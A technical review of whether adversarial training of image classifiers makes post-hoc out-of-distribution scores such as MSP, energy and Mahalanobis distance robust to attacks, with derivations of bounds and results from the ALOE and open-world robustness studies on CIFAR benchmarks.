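# Do adversarially trained classifiers make post-hoc out-of-distribution scores robust?

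## Outlier scores, adversarial training and how a detector is attacked

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of its training classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photo of a house number "frog" or "truck", sometimes with near-total confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to catch such pictures before anyone acts on the label. Images from the distribution and classes of the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and images from outside those classes are called outliers. The detectors that need the least computation leave the trained classifier, known as the backbone, unchanged. They compute a single number, called a post-hoc score, from its outputs or internal features and flag the image if the score is too low.

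Another, better-known weakness of classifiers is that anyone with access to the network can alter the predicted class by changing each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which replaces the clean training images with worst-case perturbed versions. Its ordinary form uses only ID images.

It can be argued either way whether a classifier that resists small perturbations of its own kind of image also yields a score that resists them on other kinds. The same weights process both, so features that barely move for a perturbed cat may barely move for a perturbed house number. But outliers never appear in the training, and no term of the objective constrains the network's behaviour around them. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, lean towards "no" for the second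 reason, and add that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, on which good detection partly depends.

### The scores

For an image $x$, the network computes a feature vector $z$ (the output of the second-to-last layer) and from it $K$ logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. In this report, a high score always means "looks in-distribution", so where the literature defines a distance or an energy, the score is its negative.

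The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as an outlier score. It also warned that MSP is a poor measure of confidence in itself, since random noise fed to the paper's handwritten-digit classifier got an average probability of 91%. MSP is still usable because in-distribution (ID) images tend to get even higher values, and a detector needs only the ordering. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) still rated MSP a baseline that takes some effort to beat.

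Softmax throws away the overall size of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

(The general form has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) The two scores are related through the largest logit: $s_{\text{energy}} = \max_k f_k - \log s_{\text{MSP}}$. When the network is almost certain, the logarithm is close to zero, so the energy score is roughly the largest logit. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one image from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and one from SVHN (house numbers). Their softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99, are hard to tell apart, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Across six outlier datasets, with a threshold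 that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 51% with MSP to 33% with energy.

The Mahalanobis score reads the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian to the training features of each class. Each class $k$, with $N_k$ training images, has its own mean, and all classes share one covariance matrix:

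$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} (z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^{\top}.$$

The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the data's own spread:

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\text{MD}}(x) = -\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z).$$

Lee and colleagues justify the score somewhat indirectly. If features followed Gaussians with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form, so they suppose that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians, but often they don't. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared 44 models and traced the score's uneven performance to feature vectors whose lengths vary far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. Scaling every vector to length one fixed much of the problem. They still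 count Mahalanobis scores among the most effective on ImageNet, the standard large-scale image collection. Comparisons between papers need care because Lee and colleagues' full method also combines several layers and slightly alters each image first, whereas many later papers use only the plain last-layer version above.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at why the distance does badly when outliers resemble the training classes. With CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, only the 120 feature directions of greatest variance separated the two. The many remaining directions added roughly the same amount to everybody's distance and drowned the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features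 with the class labels ignored:

$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_k \left[\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\right].$$

Contributions to the score from feature directions that carry no class information nearly cancel. The score is in effect a likelihood ratio, comparing how likely the features are under the best-fitting class with how likely they are for training images in general, regardless of class.

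OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), scales down an image's activations for the known classes according to its distance from those classes' mean activations, and gives the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), divides the logits by a large temperature, changes the image slightly to raise the maximum softmax probability, and uses the resulting maximum as the score. The change helps because ID images tend to respond to it more. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) summarises nearest-neighbour scores as using the distance from an image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, with no Gaussian assumption.

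### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a loss $L$ small on average, where the loss is high if the network gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Adversarial training inserts an opponent:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right].$$

The inner maximum is over all perturbations $\delta$ that change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On images with 256 brightness levels per colour, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. Some experiments measure the budget by the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, and figures under the two norms are not directly comparable.

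Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation, which Madry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training in 2017, is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the loss grow.
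3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient. Each pixel has its own separate allowance, so there is no reason to spend less on one than on another.
4. Project back: wherever the total change exceeds $\epsilon$, cut it down to $\epsilon$, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Each step of the attack computes $x_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right]$, where $\Pi$ is the projection and $\alpha$ is the step size. Azizmalayeri and colleagues mostly use ten steps with $\alpha = 2.5\,\epsilon/10$, which is two brightness levels per step when the budget $\epsilon$ is 8/255. During training, the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, and the process repeats with the next batch.

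The objective above is ID-only adversarial training, since every $x$ is an ID image with a correct label. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares it with a version that adds a second term. That term applies worst-case perturbations to images from an auxiliary outlier collection and penalises the network for any output other than equal probabilities for all classes. Outlier-aware methods like this may well give a more robust detector, but when they do, part of the improvement comes from the outliers, so the result no longer shows what robust features provide by themselves.

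### Pointing the attack at the score

An attacker who wants to fool a detector can keep the whole PGD procedure and swap the objective. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the field, put the change plainly: the attack follows the gradient of the outlier score where it used to follow the gradient of the classification loss. For a score $s$, the update is

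$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x s(x_t)\right] \quad \text{for an outlier},$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x s(x_t)\right] \quad \text{for an ID image}.$$

A detector attack (some papers call it "end-to-end") raises the scores of outliers so that the detector accepts them, and lowers the scores of in-distribution (ID) images so that the detector rejects them. Neither objective uses class labels. A classifier attack is designed to change the predicted class and affects the detection score only as a side effect.

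Chen and colleagues illustrate the two directions with a car's vision system. In one, a perturbed mailbox gets past the detector, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the car brakes unnecessarily. In the other, the detector rejects a perturbed stop sign as out-of-distribution, and the car never receives the instruction to stop. The classifier may have labelled that stop sign correctly, so its robustness in the usual sense would not have helped.

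Researchers often maximise a stand-in for the score. For softmax-based scores, Chen and colleagues push ID images towards equal probabilities for all classes and outliers towards low entropy, with nearly all the probability on one class. For their multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, they attack the logistic regression that combines the layers and leave the detector's own input-nudging step out of the attack's calculations. Shortcuts like these and the limited number of steps all lead to underestimates of the possible damage. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so the damage it does is a lower bound, and a detector that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

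Experiments report three settings, according to which images the attacker may touch: only ID images (In), only outliers (Out), or both kinds (Both).

### AUROC and FPR95 under attack

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. A perfect detector gets 1 and a random one 0.5. AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on the proportion of outliers in the test.

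In an invented example, three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three outliers score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one ID image and one outlier, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the clean AUROC, the value with no image perturbed, is 8/9. Now suppose an attacker can move any score by 0.24.

| Images attacked | ID scores | Outlier scores | AUROC | Outliers accepted if all ID images are |
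|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 8/9 | 1 of 3 |
| In | 0.66, 0.56, 0.36 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 5/9 | 2 of 3 |
| Out | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.94, 0.74, 0.54 | 5/9 | 2 of 3 |
| Both | 0.66, 0.56, 0.36 | 0.94, 0.74, 0.54 | 2/9 | 3 of 3 |

The last column is a simplified version of FPR95, the other common metric. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only three ID images, the nearest equivalent is a threshold that accepts all three.

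The 2/9 in the bottom row is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing because the attacker chooses the errors. Once the attack can move scores further than the gap between the two groups, it can place outliers above ID images, and AUROC can fall all the way to 0. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the other way. Under attack, a detector with an AUROC of 0.4 is worse than one that gives every image the same score, which gets 0.5 (counting ties as half) and can't be attacked.

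Attacking both ID images and outliers is the hardest setting because the two groups' scores move towards each other. In the example, each score shifts by 0.24, so the gap between any ID image and any outlier narrows by 0.48. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe this as effectively doubling the budget. They also consider it less realistic than attacking one group alone. That seems right for someone trying to get outliers past a filter, who has no reason to alter the ID images.

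The example also assumes that every score moves equally far, which isn't true in practice. How far an attack with a given pixel budget can move a score depends on the image, the scoring method and, above all, the backbone. On ordinary backbones, it is far enough to make the detector fail. In the 2022 comparison by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, one backbone was a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained without any adversarial component. Using MSP on CIFAR-10 against eight outlier datasets, it reached a clean AUROC of 0.975. When only the outliers were attacked, at a budget of 8/255, its AUROC fell to 0.172.

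## What adversarial training on in-distribution images guarantees for a score

Adversarial training keeps a loss low on perturbed ID images, whereas an attack on a detector perturbs an image to change its score. For MSP, a short derivation links the loss to the score on ID images. The energy score and feature distances have no such link even on ID images, and no score has one on outliers.

### A lower bound for MSP

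The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose that training has worked well enough to bring the worst-case loss, averaged over ID images, below some number $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] < B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log p_y(x+\delta)\right] > -B.$$

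Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, such as the exponential, the average of the function's values is at least the function of the average. The exponential is also increasing, so the perturbation that minimises $\log p_y$ minimises $p_y$ too. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} p_y(x+\delta)\right] > e^{-B}.$$

MSP is the largest of the class probabilities, so on every perturbed image it is at least $p_y$, and the same bound holds for it:

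$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s_{\text{MSP}}(x+\delta)\right] > e^{-B}.$$

With $B = 0.7$, the average worst-case MSP is above $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50$. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) published the bound in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* to support a detection method that deliberately perturbs images. Their proof assumes that the predicted class is correct, but the last step above makes that assumption unnecessary.

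The bound covers every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker found it, so it applies to detector attacks on ID images even though training used only classifier attacks. A value of 0.50 is also well above 0.1, the lowest MSP possible with ten classes. The bound equals 0.1 for a network that always outputs equal probabilities (its loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$).

But it only concerns an average, and detection depends on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose an attacker can push 30% of the ID images to equal probabilities for all ten classes but cannot affect the other 70%, which the network classifies with near certainty. The mean worst-case loss is $0.3 \times 2.3 = 0.69$, so the condition with $B = 0.7$ holds. Yet any threshold that accepts 95% of the attacked ID images must equal the lowest possible MSP value, so the detector also accepts every outlier.

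Researchers get $B$ by estimating the worst-case loss with PGD, which may miss the worst perturbation, so $B$ can be too low and the resulting bound too optimistic. Measuring the loss on training images would make the bound even more optimistic because of robust overfitting. As *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes, the error on perturbed training images keeps falling late in training while performance on perturbed test images gets worse. On CIFAR-10, this effect is fairly mild at a budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets such as 8/255. A detector works on new images, so $B$ has to be measured on held-out images.

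Losses on held-out images are unlikely to be small. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, trained a small network with standard adversarial training and measured 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under PGD. Whenever the network is wrong, another class has a higher probability than the true one, so $p_y$ is below one half and the loss is above 0.69. The mean loss must then be at least $0.51 \times 0.69 \approx 0.35$, so the bound can't guarantee an average MSP above 0.70. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy under attack was 24%, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.59. The actual guarantees are presumably lower, since a network under attack is often confidently wrong. MSP may stay high in those cases, because it measures confidence in the predicted class whether or not that class is correct, but the bound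 doesn't account for this.

The bound holds only for the perturbation budget and norm used in the training loss. It does not cover an attacker who uses twice that budget or concentrates a large change on a few pixels.

### Energy is free to move

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax, and therefore the cross-entropy, unchanged, but raises the energy score by that constant. For example, the logits $(4, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -2, -3)$ both give the first class a probability of 0.94, but their energy scores are 4.07 and 1.07.

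Adding an image-dependent constant $c(x)$ to all the logits of an adversarially trained classifier leaves its predictions, MSP and worst-case loss unchanged on every image. But if $c$ changes steeply enough with the pixels, a small perturbation can change the energy score by an arbitrarily large amount. So no value of $B$, however low, limits how much a detector attack can change the energy score.

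Real networks have somewhat less freedom than this. The gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes, and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrinks that sum towards zero. If the logits of an image do average zero, its energy score is determined by its probabilities:

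$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x).$$

This doesn't help much, because the smallest probabilities have the most influence in the formula, and the loss hardly constrains them. In a ten-class problem, two images that each have a probability of 0.9 for the true class have the same cross-entropy, but their energy scores can differ widely. The score is 4.1 if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, and 11.3 if one class gets nearly all of it and the other eight get one in a million each.

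How much energy moves in practice is a matter for measurement, and a small literature has measured it, mostly for other reasons. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) recast the ordinary softmax classifier as a model of the images themselves, in which an image's probability density is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, where $E(x)$ is the negative of the energy score. Low energy then means a likely image. In this notation the loss splits into two terms,

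$$L(x, y) = E(x, y) - E(x), \qquad \text{with} \quad E(x,y) = -f_y(x),$$

and the logit-shift argument becomes the remark that the loss fixes only the difference between them. The detection score depends on $E(x)$ alone.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, tracked $E(x,y)$ and $E(x)$ over 50 epochs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each attack raised $E(x,y)$, and each weight update lowered it again for the perturbed images. But the effect of the updates on $E(x)$ fluctuated around zero, and they conclude that this term "has not been well optimized". They were studying image generation with robust classifiers, and they got better images by dropping $E(x)$ from the procedure. An energy-based detector can't drop $E(x)$, because it uses that term as its score.

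Attacks on the classifier do move $E(x)$, and the direction depends on the attack. An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong class, maximises $E(x,y) - E(x)$ and so has a reason to lower $E(x)$. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that such attacks produce images with lower energy than natural ones. Mirza and colleagues confirmed it on a non-robust CIFAR-10 network: untargeted PGD cut accuracy to 0% while making the images look *more* in-distribution than the originals. An attack aimed at one particular wrong class had the opposite effect, and some other attacks barely changed the energy at all. (This makes it hard to accept the general description in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which places adversarial samples among high-energy, low-density images.)

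Attacks change the energy less in robust networks. Mirza and colleagues compared eight published CIFAR-10 defences, with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%, and plotted the difference in energy between each test image and its attacked version. The differences tended to be closer to zero in models with higher robust accuracy. This is probably the best evidence that adversarial training stabilises energy on ID images even though it doesn't explicitly target energy. However, it is a correlation over only eight models, several of which also used extra or synthetic training data, and the attacks targeted the classifier rather than the energy score.

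The same paper shows that this steadiness can fail. During standard adversarial training, clean and perturbed training images had similar energies until late in the run, when the perturbed images' energies rose above the clean ones just as the error on attacked test images began to rise. By then most perturbed training images had a loss close to zero, so $E(x,y)$ and $E(x)$ were moving together, which is the logit shift occurring in an actual network.

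TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the output probabilities for a clean image and its perturbed version, kept the energies close throughout. Mirza and colleagues explain this by rewriting the TRADES penalty in terms of energies, which includes the term $E(x) - E(x^\star)$ for a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x^\star$. This explanation is incomplete. TRADES does seem to steady energy, but its objective doesn't require this, because the penalty depends only on probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the logits of the perturbed image changes the energy term, but the rest of the penalty changes by the opposite amount, so the total stays the same.

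In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on the energy difference. They report that it reduces both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting, a failure of one-step adversarial training in which robustness to PGD drops to zero within a few epochs. A guarantee for the energy score would need some term of this kind, since cross-entropy alone can't supply it.

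### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis scores have a similar problem, but in more directions of feature space. The last layer maps the feature vector $z$ linearly to logits, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. With ten classes, only nine directions of feature space affect the probabilities. A ResNet-18, a common small network, has 512 features, so $z$ can move in the other 503 directions without changing the loss.

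The Mahalanobis distance uses all 512 feature directions and gives the most weight to those in which ID features vary least. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 in one of the 503 directions that don't affect the softmax output, and a perturbation moves an image's features by 1 from the class mean in that direction. The squared distance grows by $1/0.01 = 100$. If the features were Gaussian, the squared distance of an ID image to its own class mean would be around 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The perturbation would therefore move the image about three standard deviations further out without changing its predicted class or confidence.

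We can't tell from the training objective whether a small change of pixels can move the features in that way. The relative Mahalanobis distance may be safer, since movements in directions without class information largely cancel in it. This is a reason to expect some protection, but it doesn't give a bound.

### Outliers, and the case for carry-over

To keep outliers out, a detector needs an upper limit on how high an attacker can push their scores, but the bound for MSP is a lower limit for ID images. The average used to derive it includes no outliers, so in principle two classifiers could have identical losses on all perturbed ID images, and therefore the same bound, yet behave completely differently on house numbers. One might give every house number an MSP that stays at 0.2 under perturbation, while the other might let a perturbation of 8/255 raise it from 0.2 to 1.

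Training on perturbed ID images may even make a detector worse at rejecting outliers. In a toy example by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a small network learns to separate ID points in a plane from outliers. When they perturbed only the ID points during training, the region that the network accepted grew on all sides, but less on the side where the training outliers lay. ID-only training has no outliers to limit this growth, so the accepted region could well extend over images that the detector should reject. It is unclear how far this two-dimensional example applies to photographs.

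The counterargument is that the two classifiers with identical losses are a mathematical construction, and that gradient descent is unlikely to produce the steep one. On this view, a weaker response to faint noise on trucks should carry over to house numbers because the same filters process every image.

The claim that smoothness carries over has a precise form. Call $L$ the local Lipschitz constant of a score around an image $x$, meaning the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere within the budget. (For a budget on each pixel, it is the largest sum of absolute pixel gradients found there; it has nothing to do with the loss $L$ above.) Then

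$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| \le L\epsilon \qquad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

If an ID image has an MSP of 0.9 and an outlier 0.5, an attack on the outlier alone can't reverse their order as long as $L\epsilon < 0.4$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, that requires $L$ to be below about 12.7 around the outlier. If the attacker may perturb both images, the sum of the Lipschitz constants around them must stay below that figure. A small $L$ doesn't by itself make a score useful, since a constant score has $L = 0$ but can't separate ID images from outliers. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident, which can narrow the gap between the two scores and so require a smaller $L$.

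The disagreement is therefore about whether $L$ is also small around outliers. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a bound on $L$ that holds for all images. If adversarial training made this bound small enough, the carry-over argument would be proved, but for deep networks the bound is usually far too large to be informative. The actual value of $L$ depends on which units are active, since a unit with zero output passes on no change. An outlier activates a different combination of units from any training image, so even with shared filters, the network's sensitivity can be low for the combinations that occurred in training and high for others.

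There is some indirect evidence that robustness could carry over to outliers. Mirza and colleagues (2024) relay other researchers' finding that robustness can transfer to classes whose images the training never perturbed. However, the network had still learned features for those classes from labelled training images, and an outlier class has no such images. Chen, Yeh and colleagues expect robustness not to transfer to outliers, because training never includes them, and their detection method relies on outlier scores being easier to push down.

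Settling the question for a given backbone requires measurements on outliers. One would run a strong detector attack on each outlier at the training budget to raise its score, and record the largest rise. Dividing that rise by $\epsilon$ gives a lower estimate of $L$. An upper estimate requires a certification method, which computes a proven limit on the score within the budget. Running the same attack on an ordinary backbone would show how much adversarial training had changed the rise, and attacking ID images to lower their scores would show whether the change was equally large for them. The rises must then be compared with the clean gap between ID and outlier scores, for several kinds of outlier.

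Testing a score with random noise can greatly understate how far an attack can move it. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and where the score is roughly linear, the worst perturbation can move it up to about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as typical random noise of the same size per pixel. When Chen, Yeh and colleagues plotted MSP and energy along random directions around a few CIFAR-10 images and outliers, MSP looked steadier, which fits the argument about logits. However, they note that the surface would be much sharper along the gradient.

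## The first tests, 2019 and 2020

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) ran an early experiment with outliers perturbed to change the predicted class, without targeting the detection score. The attacker starts from an outlier, chooses one of the classifier's classes, and perturbs the image until the network confidently assigns it to that class. A detector based on confidence would then presumably accept the image as in-distribution. They published the work that November as *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning*.

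### Outliers against robust classifiers

Their main robust network was a wide residual network with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classified 87% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95% for the same design with ordinary training. For each starting image, they drew a target class at random, leaving out the class that the network already predicted, and ran at least 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. When they started from CIFAR-10 test images, the attack reached its target every time on the ordinary network and 23% of the time on the robust one. Most outliers were easier to move. The results for the robust network were:

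| Starting images | Average confidence before the attack | Attack success | Average confidence in the target class after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 0.93 | 22.9% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 44.9% | 0.78 |
| VOC12 (photos of everyday objects) | 0.75 | 54.9% | 0.79 |
| Internet photographs | 0.74 | 46.3% | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 87.9% | 0.86 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.81 | 5.1% | 0.60 |

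Sehwag and colleagues summarise this as a success rate up to four times higher for outliers, but the factor of four is for Gaussian noise. For photographs, the factor is between 2 and 2.4.

Even the doubling doesn't show that the network is more sensitive around outliers, because the attack's success rate depends on both the local Lipschitz constant and the gap in probability between the top class and the others. The network's average confidence is 0.93 on CIFAR-10 test images and about 0.74 on photographs of other things, so the gap tends to be smaller for the photographs. If the probabilities changed equally fast around both, the attack would still succeed more often on the photographs.

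For detection, the confidence after the attack matters more. Successful attacks on photographs ended at an average confidence of about 0.79, barely above the photographs' starting average and well below the 0.93 of clean ID images. (The before and after averages cover slightly different images because the second includes only successful attacks.) MSP ignores which class is on top, so many of these attacks may have changed very little for an MSP detector. An attack on the score would push up whichever class is easiest to raise, often the one already on top, and would probably raise confidence more. Attacks on noise did raise confidence substantially, from 0.52 to 0.86, even with random targets.

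Networks trained on handwritten digits did far worse. With adversarial training at a budget of 0.3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the attack succeeded on 1.5% of digits and on at least 95% of every other kind of starting image. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a network with certified training, which gives a proven limit on how often any attack within the budget can succeed on digits. This guarantee did not carry over to outliers. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of digits and 72% of ImageNet pictures.

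A plausible reason is that digit images consist almost entirely of near-black and near-white pixels. A network can become robust on them by ignoring small deviations from black and white, which doesn't help with the mid-greys of a photograph. CIFAR-10 covers ordinary pixel values much better, and robustness learned on it carried over to other photographs much better too.

The attack's success also depends heavily on its budget. At 1/255, the robust CIFAR-10 network would have looked almost immune, because the attack succeeded on only about 1% of ID images, 3% to 4% of the photographs and 11% of the noise images. At 16/255, twice the training budget, the attack succeeded on 66% of ID images and 84% to 91% of the photographs.

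Sehwag and colleagues then tried outlier-aware training. They gave the network an extra "background" class and 5,000 outliers from a single dataset, and perturbed these outliers during training too. With ImageNet pictures as the training outliers, the attack's success rate at 8/255 fell from 45% to 7% on new ImageNet pictures and from 89% to 0% on noise, but only from 55% to 36% on VOC12. With digits instead, the rate on ImageNet pictures barely changed (43%). Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. These success rates probably understate how often the network failed to put outliers in the background class, because an attack counted as successful only if the network put the image in the one class drawn for it, and not in any of the other nine.

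They attacked ODIN on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but never attacked a post-hoc score on a robust backbone. ODIN's FPR95 on perturbed photographs was between 69% and 82% at 8/255 and at least 97% at 16/255. A follow-up, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), attacked the detector and classifier together and reported a success rate close to 100%.

### ALOE and its ID-only baseline

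Chen and colleagues made the missing measurement in 2020, though mainly as a baseline for their own method, ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure). It adds a term for perturbed outliers to the ID-only objective and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(u+\delta)\right].$$

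In the second term, $u$ is an outlier from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. Chen and colleagues removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. The quantity in the second bracket has its minimum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally probable. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

This second term supplies the upper limit on outlier scores that ID-only training lacks. If the top class has probability $m$, the bracket is smallest when the other classes share the rest equally, so

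$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k \;\ge\; g(m) = -\frac{1}{K}\left[\log m + (K-1)\log\frac{1-m}{K-1}\right].$$

The function $g$ is convex and increases from its minimum at $m = 1/K$. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30, $g(0.5) = 2.67$ and $g(0.9) = 4.06$. Jensen's inequality, applied as for ID images, then implies that if a network's worst-case outlier loss averages 2.67, its worst-case MSP on those outliers averages at most 0.5. This bound has the same weaknesses as the one for ID images. It also covers only outliers like those in the auxiliary collection, and a detector will be given other kinds too.

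The comparison networks are trained with simplified versions of the loss. Removing the second term leaves ID-only adversarial training. Setting $\delta = 0$ in only the second term trains the network on perturbed ID images and clean outliers. Setting it to zero in both terms gives outlier exposure, a well-known method with no adversarial component.

The main experiments used a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, for both training and attack. The attack took ten steps and perturbed both ID images and outliers (the Both setting). The backbone was a DenseNet, a compact convolutional network. The results below use MSP and are averaged over six outlier datasets (house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes).

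| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC, clean | CIFAR-10 AUROC, attacked | CIFAR-10 FPR95, attacked | CIFAR-100 AUROC, clean | CIFAR-100 AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 | 100% | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Clean ID, clean outliers | 0.985 | 0.251 | 100% | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Perturbed ID only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 98% | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Perturbed ID, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 89% | 0.846 | 0.538 |
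| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 54% | 0.837 | 0.612 |

A change of one brightness level was enough to reverse the ordinary detector's ranking almost completely. ID-only adversarial training recovered much of the lost AUROC on CIFAR-10 but less on CIFAR-100, where AUROC under attack was still below the 0.5 that a constant score would get. The drop in clean AUROC did not track the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean AUROC fell by 0.044 although accuracy fell only from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by nearly five points and clean AUROC did not change.

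On CIFAR-10, ID-only training closed about 70% of the AUROC gap between the ordinary network and ALOE, but it achieved much less of the improvement in FPR95. At the usual threshold, the ID-only detector accepted 98% of attacked outliers, and most of the improvement came only when the training outliers were perturbed too.

The classifier's accuracy explains much of this discrepancy. When a perturbation changes the predicted class, the top two classes tie at some point between the original image and the perturbed one. That point is also within the budget, and MSP there is at most 0.5. A classifier attack reduced the ID-only network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 93.0% to 84.8%, so at least 8% of the ID images have a perturbation that lowers MSP to 0.5 or less. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images under the strongest possible attack therefore can't be higher than 0.5. On this network,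 attacked outliers seem to have easily exceeded whatever threshold the actual attack produced.

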